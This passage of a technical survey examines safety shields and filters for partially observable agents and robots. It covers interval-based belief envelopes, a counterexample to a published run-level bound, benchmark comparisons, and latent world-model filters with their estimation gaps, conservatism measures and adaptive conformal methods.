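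McCormick's method replaces each product u_s = y_s · w_s with four linear inequalities built from the limits on y_s and w_s. In the crossing example, y = 0.5 and w = 0.8 give a product of 0.40, while the inequalities allow any value from 0.39 to 0.41. This slack does not loosen the final limits, because each w_s occurs in only one product and can take any value in its interval. For y = 0.5, the product can range from 0.35 to 0.45 under either the exact equation or the inequalities.

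The Charnes–Cooper method removes the division by rescaling all the unknowns so that the products u_s add up to one. This rescaling doesn't change the extremes. At the lower extreme of the example, the products are 0.28 and 0.24, and multiplying them by 25/13 gives the new probabilities, 7/13 and 6/13.

Finally, a template fixes the shape of the new envelope. Scarbro and Mangal use the simplest one, which records only the lowest and highest probability of each state and loses any relationship between the states' probabilities. For instance, if two states have equal probability in every possible belief, the envelope may also contain beliefs in which their probabilities differ. With 16 states, the update needs at least 32 linear programs, one for each limit. More detailed templates would give a tighter envelope but take longer to compute.

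To check an action, the shield solves one more linear program, which finds the lowest value of φ(a, b) in the envelope. It allows the action if that value is at least β.

In 200 simulated TaxiNet runs, this lowest value was on average about 0.05 below the lowest value in a large sample of beliefs that the intervals can produce. The sample may miss some unfavourable beliefs, so the envelope may be tighter than the 0.05 gap suggests. When the sampled error rates had to stay constant throughout a run, the gap was 0.06. Gaps of this size matter for a shield with a threshold of 0.9 or 0.95.

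### From one step to a whole run

If all the intervals contain their true rates, the agent stays in the certified set of safe states, C, at each step with probability at least βγ, as it does under a belief threshold with known rates. Scarbro and Mangal's theorem extends this to a whole run. It states that, with confidence λ over the labelled data,

Pr(the agent stays in C for H steps) ≥ (βγ)ᴴ.

The confidence λ is the probability that the data would produce correct intervals. If the intervals are correct, a run is safe with probability at least (βγ)ᴴ, but if they are not, this bound may be wrong for every run.

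With β = 0.95, γ = 1 and 20 steps, the bound is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. Raising the bound to 99 per cent requires a β of about 0.9995.

### Having stayed safe is extra information

The theorem doesn't hold in general. Suppose a robot drives through ten rooms in a row. One of them, equally likely to be any of the ten, is forbidden, but the robot cannot sense which. It can always wait where it is, and it can leave the forbidden room by driving on.

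Let β = 0.9 and γ = 1. Before each move, the robot's belief assigns a 90 per cent probability to the next room being permitted. This probability never changes, because the robot cannot observe whether it has already been in the forbidden room. The shield therefore allows all ten moves. According to the theorem, the robot stays out of the forbidden room with a probability of at least 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. But a robot that drives through all ten rooms is certain to enter it.

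The error is in the appendix proof, which multiplies the probabilities of staying safe at each step. Each factor must assume that the run has been safe so far, but the proof uses the belief's probability that an action is safe given the history of actions and observations. That history does not include whether the run has been safe. If the robot has driven safely through nine rooms, the tenth must be forbidden, so the correct probability of a safe move is 0, but the belief still gives 0.9.

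*Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (Zhitnikov and Indelman, 2025) distinguishes these two beliefs. A robot that is still operating must have been safe, so its planner removes the unsafe part of the belief before the next update. A shield that did this would stop the robot after the first room, because the second room would be permitted with a probability of only 8/9. *RAO* (Santana, Thiebaux and Williams, 2016) had already derived the risk of violating a constraint during execution for planners that work with hidden states.

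A weaker bound holds without any correction. The risk that the agent first leaves C at a given step is at most 1 − βγ, and the risks of all the steps add up to at most H(1 − βγ). Therefore

Pr(the agent stays in C for H steps) ≥ 1 − H(1 − βγ).

For the ten rooms, this gives the correct answer of zero. The table compares the two bounds for 20 steps with γ = 1.

| β | Published bound | Bound from adding the risks |
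|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 12% | none |
| 0.95 | 36% | none |
| 0.99 | 82% | 80% |
| 0.999 | 98% | 98% |

The difference is therefore small for strict thresholds, but the 36 per cent figure depends on an extra condition.

The published formula holds for the probability of never failing if failure is permanent and Ω allows no action after it. Failed states then never contribute to φ, so ruling them out when the run has not failed can only increase the probability that the action is allowed. But in the ten rooms, the robot can leave the forbidden room, so driving on from there counts towards φ as a safe action. The four benchmarks treat failure as permanent, so the formula applies to their failure rates.

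### What the guarantee takes for granted

The theorem assumes that the designer knows the exact probability of every transition. Only perception is uncertain. The agent must also start in C.

The bound covers only models with finitely many states, actions and observations. A real aircraft can be at any distance from the centreline, so the designer has to divide the possible positions into classes. This introduces an error the bound does not include. Scarbro and Mangal suggest that existing methods could bound this error and subtract it from γ, but leave this to future work.

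The error rates must also stay within the intervals when the system is in use. A change in lighting can move them outside. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) reports counts for the TaxiNet network in bright and dark conditions. For one combination of position and heading, the network labelled 964 bright images correctly and gave 44 the same wrong heading. In the dark, it labelled 499 correctly and gave 621 that wrong heading. An interval calculated from the bright images alone would exclude the error rate in the dark.

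Finally, the model treats errors at different steps as independent, so its guarantee still fails when a lasting cause such as low sun produces errors at many steps in a row. Allowing the rates to vary within their intervals doesn't help, because a classifier that misses every obstacle while the sun is low has a miss rate of 100 per cent, far outside an interval of 1.2 to 3.1 per cent.

### Results on four benchmarks

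Scarbro and Mangal tested the shield on four tasks:

- **TaxiNet:** the aircraft has to stay near the centreline without turning too far for 20 steps. The model has 16 states and 16 observations, and its error rates come from the real network.
- **Obstacle:** in this version of Carr and colleagues' task, the agent only has to survive for 25 steps. Its 50 states produce only three different observations.
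- **CartPole:** a moving cart has to keep a pole upright for 15 steps. The model has 82 states and 82 observations, and a trained network supplies the observations.
- **Refuel:** this is a similar version of their rover task, lasting 30 steps. The model has 344 states and 29 observations, which don't tell the rover directly whether it has crashed or run out of fuel.

They compared the envelope shield with four others. The first uses only the latest observation, and the second is the belief-support shield. The third keeps a single belief, calculated from the estimated error rates. The fourth keeps 500 sampled beliefs and allows an action only if its score is at least β under every one. Since the sample can miss the worst belief, this shield lacks the envelope's guarantee.

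A deep Q-network trained without a shield chose the actions. When a shield blocked its choice, a random allowed action replaced it. A run ended when the agent failed, got stuck or reached the last step. Each result comes from 200 runs, each with error rates drawn at random from the intervals.

The first table gives the percentage of runs that failed, followed by the percentage that got stuck. Each shield with a threshold uses the β that gave the fewest failures.

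| Shield | TaxiNet | Obstacle | CartPole | Refuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest observation | 8.5 / 91.5 | 1 / 99 | 1.5 / 0 | 0 / 97.5 |
| Belief support | 9 / 91 | 1 / 99 | 1.5 / 0 | too large |
| Single belief | 35.5 / 15.5 | 16 / 52.5 | 1.5 / 0 | 0 / 84 |
| Sampled beliefs | 26.5 / 26.5 | 8.5 / 86 | 0.5 / 0 | 0 / 100 |
| Envelope | 25.5 / 21.5 | 5.5 / 80.5 | too slow | too slow |

On TaxiNet, the belief-support shield has an empty winning region. The network confuses so many states that every reachable support contains states where staying safe requires conflicting actions. The shield therefore allows no action from the start, so the failures in 9 per cent of runs can't be due to actions it allowed. A possible explanation is that some runs began in the failure state. If every state is equally likely at the start, that would happen in 6 per cent of TaxiNet runs and 2 per cent of Obstacle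 runs, which roughly matches this shield's failure rates.

The envelope shield failed less often than the single-belief shield on TaxiNet and Obstacle. On Obstacle, this was mostly because it got stuck more often, and only 14 per cent of its runs finished safely, compared with 31.5 per cent for the single-belief shield. On TaxiNet, slightly more of its runs finished safely, 53 per cent against 49 per cent.

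The order changes if each shield uses the threshold that gives it the most safe runs. The next table shows the percentage of runs that then reached the last step without failing or getting stuck.

| Shield | TaxiNet | Obstacle | CartPole | Refuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest observation | 36 | 9.5 | 98.5 | 97 |
| Belief support | 0 | 0 | 98.5 | too large |
| Single belief | 63 | 42 | 98.5 | 62 |
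| Sampled beliefs | 60 | 32.5 | 99.5 | 18.5 |
| Envelope | 53 | 31 | too slow | too slow |

By this measure, the single belief did best on TaxiNet and Obstacle. In CartPole, one observation nearly identifies the state, so all the shields that could run did about equally well.

In Refuel, the simplest shield did best by a wide margin, with 3 per cent of runs failing and none getting stuck. It used the lowest threshold tested, β = 0.5, so the result may be due more to the trained agent than to the shield. The published results include no unshielded agent for comparison.

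### How strong is the evidence for the envelope?

The envelope's advantage on TaxiNet is uncertain. With 200 runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the failure rate is 20 to 32 per cent for the envelope and 29 to 43 per cent for the single belief. Choosing the best of nine thresholds after seeing the results also favours lucky outcomes. When the envelope's threshold rose from 0.90 to 0.95, its failure rate rose from 25.5 to 34 per cent, though a stricter shield should normally fail less often.

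Another TaxiNet experiment varied the width of the intervals, with error rates chosen to cause failures. In the best envelope result at β = 0.9, 27 per cent of runs failed and 19.5 per cent got stuck, so 53.5 per cent finished safely. In the best single-belief result, 29.5 per cent failed and 0.5 per cent got stuck, so 70 per cent finished safely.

Scarbro and Mangal searched for such unfavourable error rates, keeping the rates constant during each run and, where possible, optimising them against the envelope shield. They evaluated each candidate on only five runs and probably didn't find the worst case. On Obstacle, the single-belief shield failed in 12 per cent of runs with the rates they found, fewer than the 16 per cent with random ones.

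All the envelope's measured results are much better than the theorem's bound. At β = 0.95, the bound is 36 per cent for TaxiNet and 28 per cent for Obstacle. With random error rates, 66 per cent of TaxiNet runs and 94 per cent of Obstacle runs avoided failure, including runs that got stuck.

Computation limits the envelope to small models. On TaxiNet, the envelope took 83 milliseconds per decision, compared with 21 milliseconds for the sampled beliefs and 0.009 milliseconds for a single belief. It was already impractical for CartPole's 82 states. The sampled version ran on all four tasks, taking 384 milliseconds per decision on Refuel.

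### Comparison with the conformal shield

For a direct comparison, Scarbro and Mangal replaced the TaxiNet error data with simulated taxiing data from Scarbro and colleagues, which include both single labels and prediction sets. All the shields used the same aircraft model and trained agent. The percentages below are for error rates drawn at random from the intervals.

| Shield and setting | Failed | Stuck | Safe |
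|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, 99.5% coverage | 12.5 | 85.5 | 2 |
| Conformal, 95% coverage | 75 | 0 | 25 |
| Envelope, β = 0.90 | 32 | 46 | 22 |
| Sampled beliefs, β = 0.70 | 50 | 21 | 29 |
| Single belief, β = 0.95 | 47 | 15 | 38 |

At one setting, the conformal shield had the lowest failure rate, but only one run in fifty finished safely. With 95 per cent coverage it never got stuck, but three quarters of its runs failed. The belief-based shields could use earlier observations to rule out some states, so some of their settings gave results between these extremes. The single-belief shield again completed the most runs.

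These figures are less precise than they appear, because the published confidence intervals for the three belief-based shields correspond to 100 runs each, not the stated 200. Scarbro and Mangal also assumed that the data distribution did not change, so the comparison doesn't show which approach works better when lighting or a new policy changes the images.

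## What if the states and the labels are both learned from images?

A filter can work without a list of states, but its safety then depends on the accuracy of several neural networks, which is hard to check. Most of the shields so far start from a model whose states a designer has listed. A robot arm that melts wax or pours rice has only camera images, its own commands and recordings of past attempts.

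A world model learns a substitute for the list from these recordings. Its encoder compresses each image, often together with a memory of earlier ones, into a latent state, which may be a few hundred numbers. Its dynamics model predicts the next latent state from the current one and the chosen action. The numbers have no assigned meaning, so nobody can look up which of them, if any, stands for "the pan is too hot". Another network, the failure classifier, replaces the labelling function. It learns to tell safe latent states from unsafe ones by training on recordings with marked failures.

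### Two ways to check an action

A look-ahead filter runs the world model forward for a fixed number of steps and applies the classifier to each predicted latent state. If the predicted risk of failure is too high, the filter replaces the agent's action with a fallback such as braking. It misses any danger beyond the last simulated step.

The alternative is to learn a safety value V(z) for each latent state z. Let ℓ(z) be the classifier's score, which is positive for safe states and negative for unsafe ones. The value satisfies

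V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max V(z′) },

where the maximum is over the available actions and z′ is the latent state that follows. V(z) is therefore the lowest score the agent will encounter if it acts as safely as possible from now on. If the score is 0.6 now but even the best actions lead to a state with a score of −0.2, then V(z) = −0.2 and the agent can no longer avoid failure.

A negative value means the same as a marked cell in the icy row. The algorithm in that example checked every cell, whereas here reinforcement learning estimates V from runs simulated in the world model, so errors in the model or the classifier also distort V.

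### Latent shielding and its successors

*Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) introduced latent shielding, a look-ahead filter that learns its world model and classifier from the agent's own experience. Before each step, it simulates up to 20 futures. If too many contain a violation, it tries other actions, and if none passes, the agent acts at random. An untrained classifier might label every state unsafe, which would stop the agent from exploring and the classifier from improving. Training therefore starts with the shield off and phases it in.

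An agent using latent shielding has to cause violations to learn what they look like. On a small grid with image observations, it committed 1,262 violations during training, while an unshielded agent committed 2,306. After training, the shielded agent averaged 0.3 violations per episode and the unshielded agent averaged 2.25. A shield that could query the simulator directly prevented every violation. Latent shielding has no formal guarantee, and its inventors acknowledge that safety depends on how accurately the model captures the real dynamics.

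Later work tried to turn this dependence into a theorem. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*, bounded the error that comes from simulating only a limited number of futures, but assumed that the simulation uses the true dynamics. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extended the bound to learned dynamics. Their shield estimates the probability that the next n steps are safe from the share of m simulated futures that are safe. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is within ε of the truth if two conditions hold:

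- In every state, the learned and the true distributions over next states differ by at most ε/n in total variation distance, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are.
- The number of simulated futures m is at least (2/ε²) · ln(2/δ).

The limit on the model's error shrinks with n because small errors add up over a simulated run. In the paper's Atari experiments, ε was 0.09 and n was 30, so the limit was 0.003. A model that estimated a 10 per cent chance of sliding on the ice as 9 per cent would exceed it.

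Another theorem in the paper gives the amount of data that ensures this accuracy when a model is built by counting transitions. With four actions and four possible next states, the agent would have to try each action about 11 million times in a given state to give 95 per cent confidence in the model's accuracy for that state. This is a worst-case figure, but there is no comparable figure for a neural network trained on images. The experiments also simulated only 512 futures per decision, which gives 75 per cent confidence by the paper's formula.

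Goodall and Belardinelli call the accuracy condition quite strong and suggest that it may need to hold only in the states that matter for safety. For agents that see only images, they add a theorem with a further assumption. The latent state must retain everything that past observations and actions reveal about the true state:

Pr(true state | history) = Pr(true state | latent state).

If it does, a model that predicts the next latent state more accurately also has a smaller bound on its error about the real state. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) extends both results to continuous states and actions. Its accuracy condition instead requires the Kullback–Leibler divergence to be at most ε²/(2n²) in every state.

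Neither paper verified these conditions for its trained models. In five Atari games, the shielded agents committed 21 to 97 per cent fewer violations during training than the same agents without a shield. Even the lowest count was 10,936, and each figure comes from a single training run. In three simulated driving tasks, with five runs each, the agent with the best version of the shield committed 43 to 63 per cent fewer violations than an agent that only received penalties, but also earned less reward.

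Shielding caused a new problem in the driving tasks. When the reward-seeking policy steered through a hazard, the shield braked, but the policy then steered the same way again, and the cycle repeated. Penalising the policy for predicted violations made it choose safer routes itself.

### Dangers that the latent state leaves out

The assumption that the latent state retains everything relevant can fail badly. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested this assumption with a real robot arm. They distinguish estimation gaps, where the robot can't tell whether it is currently violating a safety constraint, from prediction gaps, where it recognises a failure once it has happened but can't foresee it.

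To test the estimation gap, Kim and colleagues used a task in which the arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax exceeded 72 °C. A colour camera shows melting but not temperature, while an infrared camera shows temperature as brightness. They trained one world model on colour images and another on both colour and infrared images, then learned a safety value in each. The filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials with both cameras, but failed to do so in 17 with the colour camera alone.

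The usual accuracy figure concealed the problem. A simple classifier on the encoded colour images was right 87 per cent of the time, mainly because most images were safe. When safe and unsafe images counted equally, its accuracy fell to 63 per cent. Kim and colleagues therefore also estimated

I(Y; X) / H(Y),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the safety label Y, and I(Y; X) is the amount by which the image X reduces it. The estimate was 0.22 for colour images and 0.80 for infrared.

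Their remedy uses the infrared camera only during training. The encoder receives colour images, but the model has to reconstruct both the colour and the infrared image. Each result below comes from 20 trials. A brightness of 0.75 marks overheating.

| World model | Trials in which the arm lifted the pan | Brightness when the filter intervened |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 15% | 0.59 ± 0.30 |
| Colour and infrared | 100% | 0.70 ± 0.07 |
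| Colour only, trained to reconstruct infrared | 100% | 0.52 ± 0.21 |

The colour-only filter often intervened in time, but its fallback left the pan on the hotplate. The extra training apparently led the model to predict that lifting the pan cools the wax. The colour image still did not show the temperature, so the filter had to estimate when to act, and it intervened earlier and less consistently than the filter with both cameras.

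Such a filter can learn the wrong behaviour. In one simulation, a vehicle heats up on a hot surface, but its colour image shows the damage only after it has left. A filter that used only colour images learned to keep the vehicle on the hot surface, where the classifier never registered a failure. The agent that reversed through traffic lights it could not see exploited the same kind of blind spot.

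In the experiment on the prediction gap, the arm was supposed to tilt an opaque bottle, which was either empty or full of rice, without spilling any. The colour camera can show a spill but not what is in the bottle. In more than half of the 50 trials with a full bottle, the colour-only model put the risk of the movement that caused the spill below 20 per cent. A model that also received readings from a touch sensor on the gripper did so only once.

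Kim and colleagues left the world model unchanged and used conformal prediction to choose the predicted risk at which the filter stops the arm. They aimed to let through at most 12 per cent of the movements that would cause a spill. This required a threshold of 24 per cent for the model with touch, but only 2 per cent for the colour-only model. Both filters then spilled rice in 14 per cent of trials with a full bottle. With an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, the filter with touch allowed it in 60 per cent of trials and the colour-only filter in 18 per cent. Calibration can therefore compensate for missing information, but it makes the robot refuse more safe movements. Calibration also required 50 real spills, which would be unacceptable if a failure could injure someone.

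### How much caution a latent state forces on a filter

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) presents a way to count such refusals from recorded data. If the encoder gives two states the same latent state, a filter that receives only the latent state and the proposed action must make the same decision in both. When the action is safe in one state and unsafe in the other, the filter is wrong in at least one, however good its classifier is.

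Two images almost never produce exactly the same latent state, so Mootz and colleagues group similar latent states and similar actions into cells. They then measure the overlap, which is the share of safe recorded transitions that lie in a cell with at least one unsafe transition.

| Cell | Safe transitions | Unsafe transitions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0 |
| 2 | 30 | 1 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 |

The overlap is 50 per cent, because cells 2 and 3 contain 50 of the 100 safe transitions. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no unsafe transition must refuse both cells but need not refuse any others. The overlap is therefore the smallest share of safe transitions that such a filter can refuse.

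A belief-support shield must also treat states alike when it cannot tell them apart, so if an action is dangerous in one of them, the shield blocks it in all of them. In the corridor, it blocks a move right whenever the robot might be in cell 4.

The corridor's designer listed the cells and the image each one produces, so the shield can work out that the robot may be in cell 4 even if no robot has ever fallen from there. An encoder, by contrast, merges states during training and leaves no list of the states it merged. The overlap reveals a merger only if the recordings contain both safe and unsafe examples of the merged states. If every recorded bottle had been empty, all the colour images of tilted bottles would be labelled safe, and the overlap would be zero. Kim and colleagues call the hidden states of a classical model "known unknowns" and information missing from a learned latent state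 "unknown unknowns".

States can also become indistinguishable either when the camera records the image or when the encoder processes it. The colour camera did not record the wax's temperature, so no encoder could fully recover it from the image. In other cases the image shows the danger, but the encoder discards it because it is trained to predict the next latent state, not to preserve information relevant to safety. A second encoder can then recover that information from the image.

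Mootz and colleagues tested this second case in a simulated maze, where a planner pushes a ball towards a goal and a block stands in a random place. The encoder receives a camera image, which shows the block, and the ball's position and speed, which contain no information about it. The filter checks pushes in groups of five and brakes the ball if it rejects a group. A group is unsafe if the ball touches the block or a wall during the pushes or while braking.

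They compared three filters that use the safety labels in different places. They calibrated each filter's threshold to accept at most 2 per cent of unsafe actions on average, and all three came close to that rate on test data.

| Where the safety labels enter | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Unsafe actions involving the block accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier on top of an unchanged world model | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
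| The training of the world model itself | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| A separate encoder trained only on the labels | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

The first design met its 2 per cent target even though it accepted 15 per cent of the actions that would hit the block. Most unsafe actions involve walls and can be identified from the ball's position, so the average hid the failures at the block. Overall coverage at the crossings hid the missed blockages in the same way.

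To check whether the encoders kept information about the block, Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes that differ only in the block's position, so that the same action is safe in one and unsafe in the other. In the unchanged world model, the latent states of the two scenes were typically about 80,000 times closer together than those of unrelated scenes. Its filter refused the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116. The separate encoder's filter made the right decision in both scenes for 86 per cent of pairs. Adding the labels to the world model's training raised its figure only from 0 to 10 per cent.

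Without a filter, the planner reached 72 per cent of the reachable goals, but 48 per cent of all episodes ended in a collision. The separate encoder's filter preserved the success rate and reduced collisions to about 7 per cent. The other two filters reduced collisions further, to about 4 and 1 per cent, but in most episodes they avoided them by stopping the ball short of the goal.

The overlap depends on the size of the cells, so it is useful for comparing encoders but means little as an absolute number. For the separate encoder, it was 52 to 54 per cent when the latent states were divided into 50 groups instead of 100, and 37 per cent with 200 groups. Trained classifiers can also make different decisions within a cell, which is why the first design refused 30 per cent of safe actions rather than 96 per cent.

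Some refusals are due to the classifier rather than the encoder. A classifier that received the true positions of the ball and the block still refused 26 per cent of safe actions, more than the one that used the separate encoder. The results come from one maze and one world model. The calibration data come from random actions, so the 2 per cent bound doesn't extend to the actions the planner proposes.

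### Becoming more cautious when predictions fail

Even if the latent state keeps the right information, the world model may predict its changes wrongly. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, use these mistakes as a warning signal. Their filter repeats the following steps while the robot moves:

1. It measures the distance between the latent state the model predicted and the one the encoder computes from the new image.
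2. It uses the distances so far to set a radius of uncertainty around the next prediction.
3. It searches within that radius for the latent state with the lowest safety value, and uses that value to decide whether to intervene.

The radius follows a rule called adaptive conformal inference. At step t, it is the 1 − α_t quantile of the past errors, and α_t changes according to

α_{t+1} = α_t + λ(α − err_t),

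where err_t is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, every miss lowers α_t by 0.04, which tends to widen the radius, and every hit raises it by 0.01. The two balance when one prediction in five misses. This works even if conditions change during the run. The radius also has an upper limit, calibrated on earlier runs, because a search that strays too far finds latent states that match no real situation.

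Cao and Bansal prove a bound on how often the error exceeds the radius. In their hardware tests, the settings give the following result for a run of T steps. With probability at least 75 per cent, the share of steps with an error outside the radius is at most

0.45 + 17/T.

For a ten-second run at 15 steps per second, this is 56 per cent. The bound assumes that the new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, but the filter's interventions can make this assumption false. The bound also doesn't limit the size of the errors or rule out errors at dangerous moments, so it doesn't bound the probability of an accident. Cao and Bansal state that their method has no formal safety guarantee.

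The evidence for fewer accidents therefore comes from experiments. In one simulation, a car entered a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. A competing filter checks for disagreement between several learned models, but all of them made the same wrong prediction, so it detected no problem and the car crashed. Another filter compares the safety value with its own later estimates, which were consistent with each other but wrong. The prediction error rose as soon as the car entered the zone, and Cao and Bansal's filter steered it away from the obstacle.

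The researchers replayed 20 successful and 20 failed throws on a real robot arm that uses a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. They tested four filters under each of three conditions, for a total of 480 runs. When the world model received delayed images, the new filter prevented twice as many failures as the best competing filter. The replays show whether a filter intervenes in time, but not whether the robot could then complete its task. In simulations of a different arm task, where the robot had to continue, the new filter left more episodes unfinished when the model's timing was wrong or its images were delayed.

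Prediction errors can reveal only mistakes about things the latent state represents. If the encoder discards the block in the maze, the predicted and observed latent states both omit the block and can match until the ball hits it. The error could also stay small in the colour-only wax model while the wax overheats.
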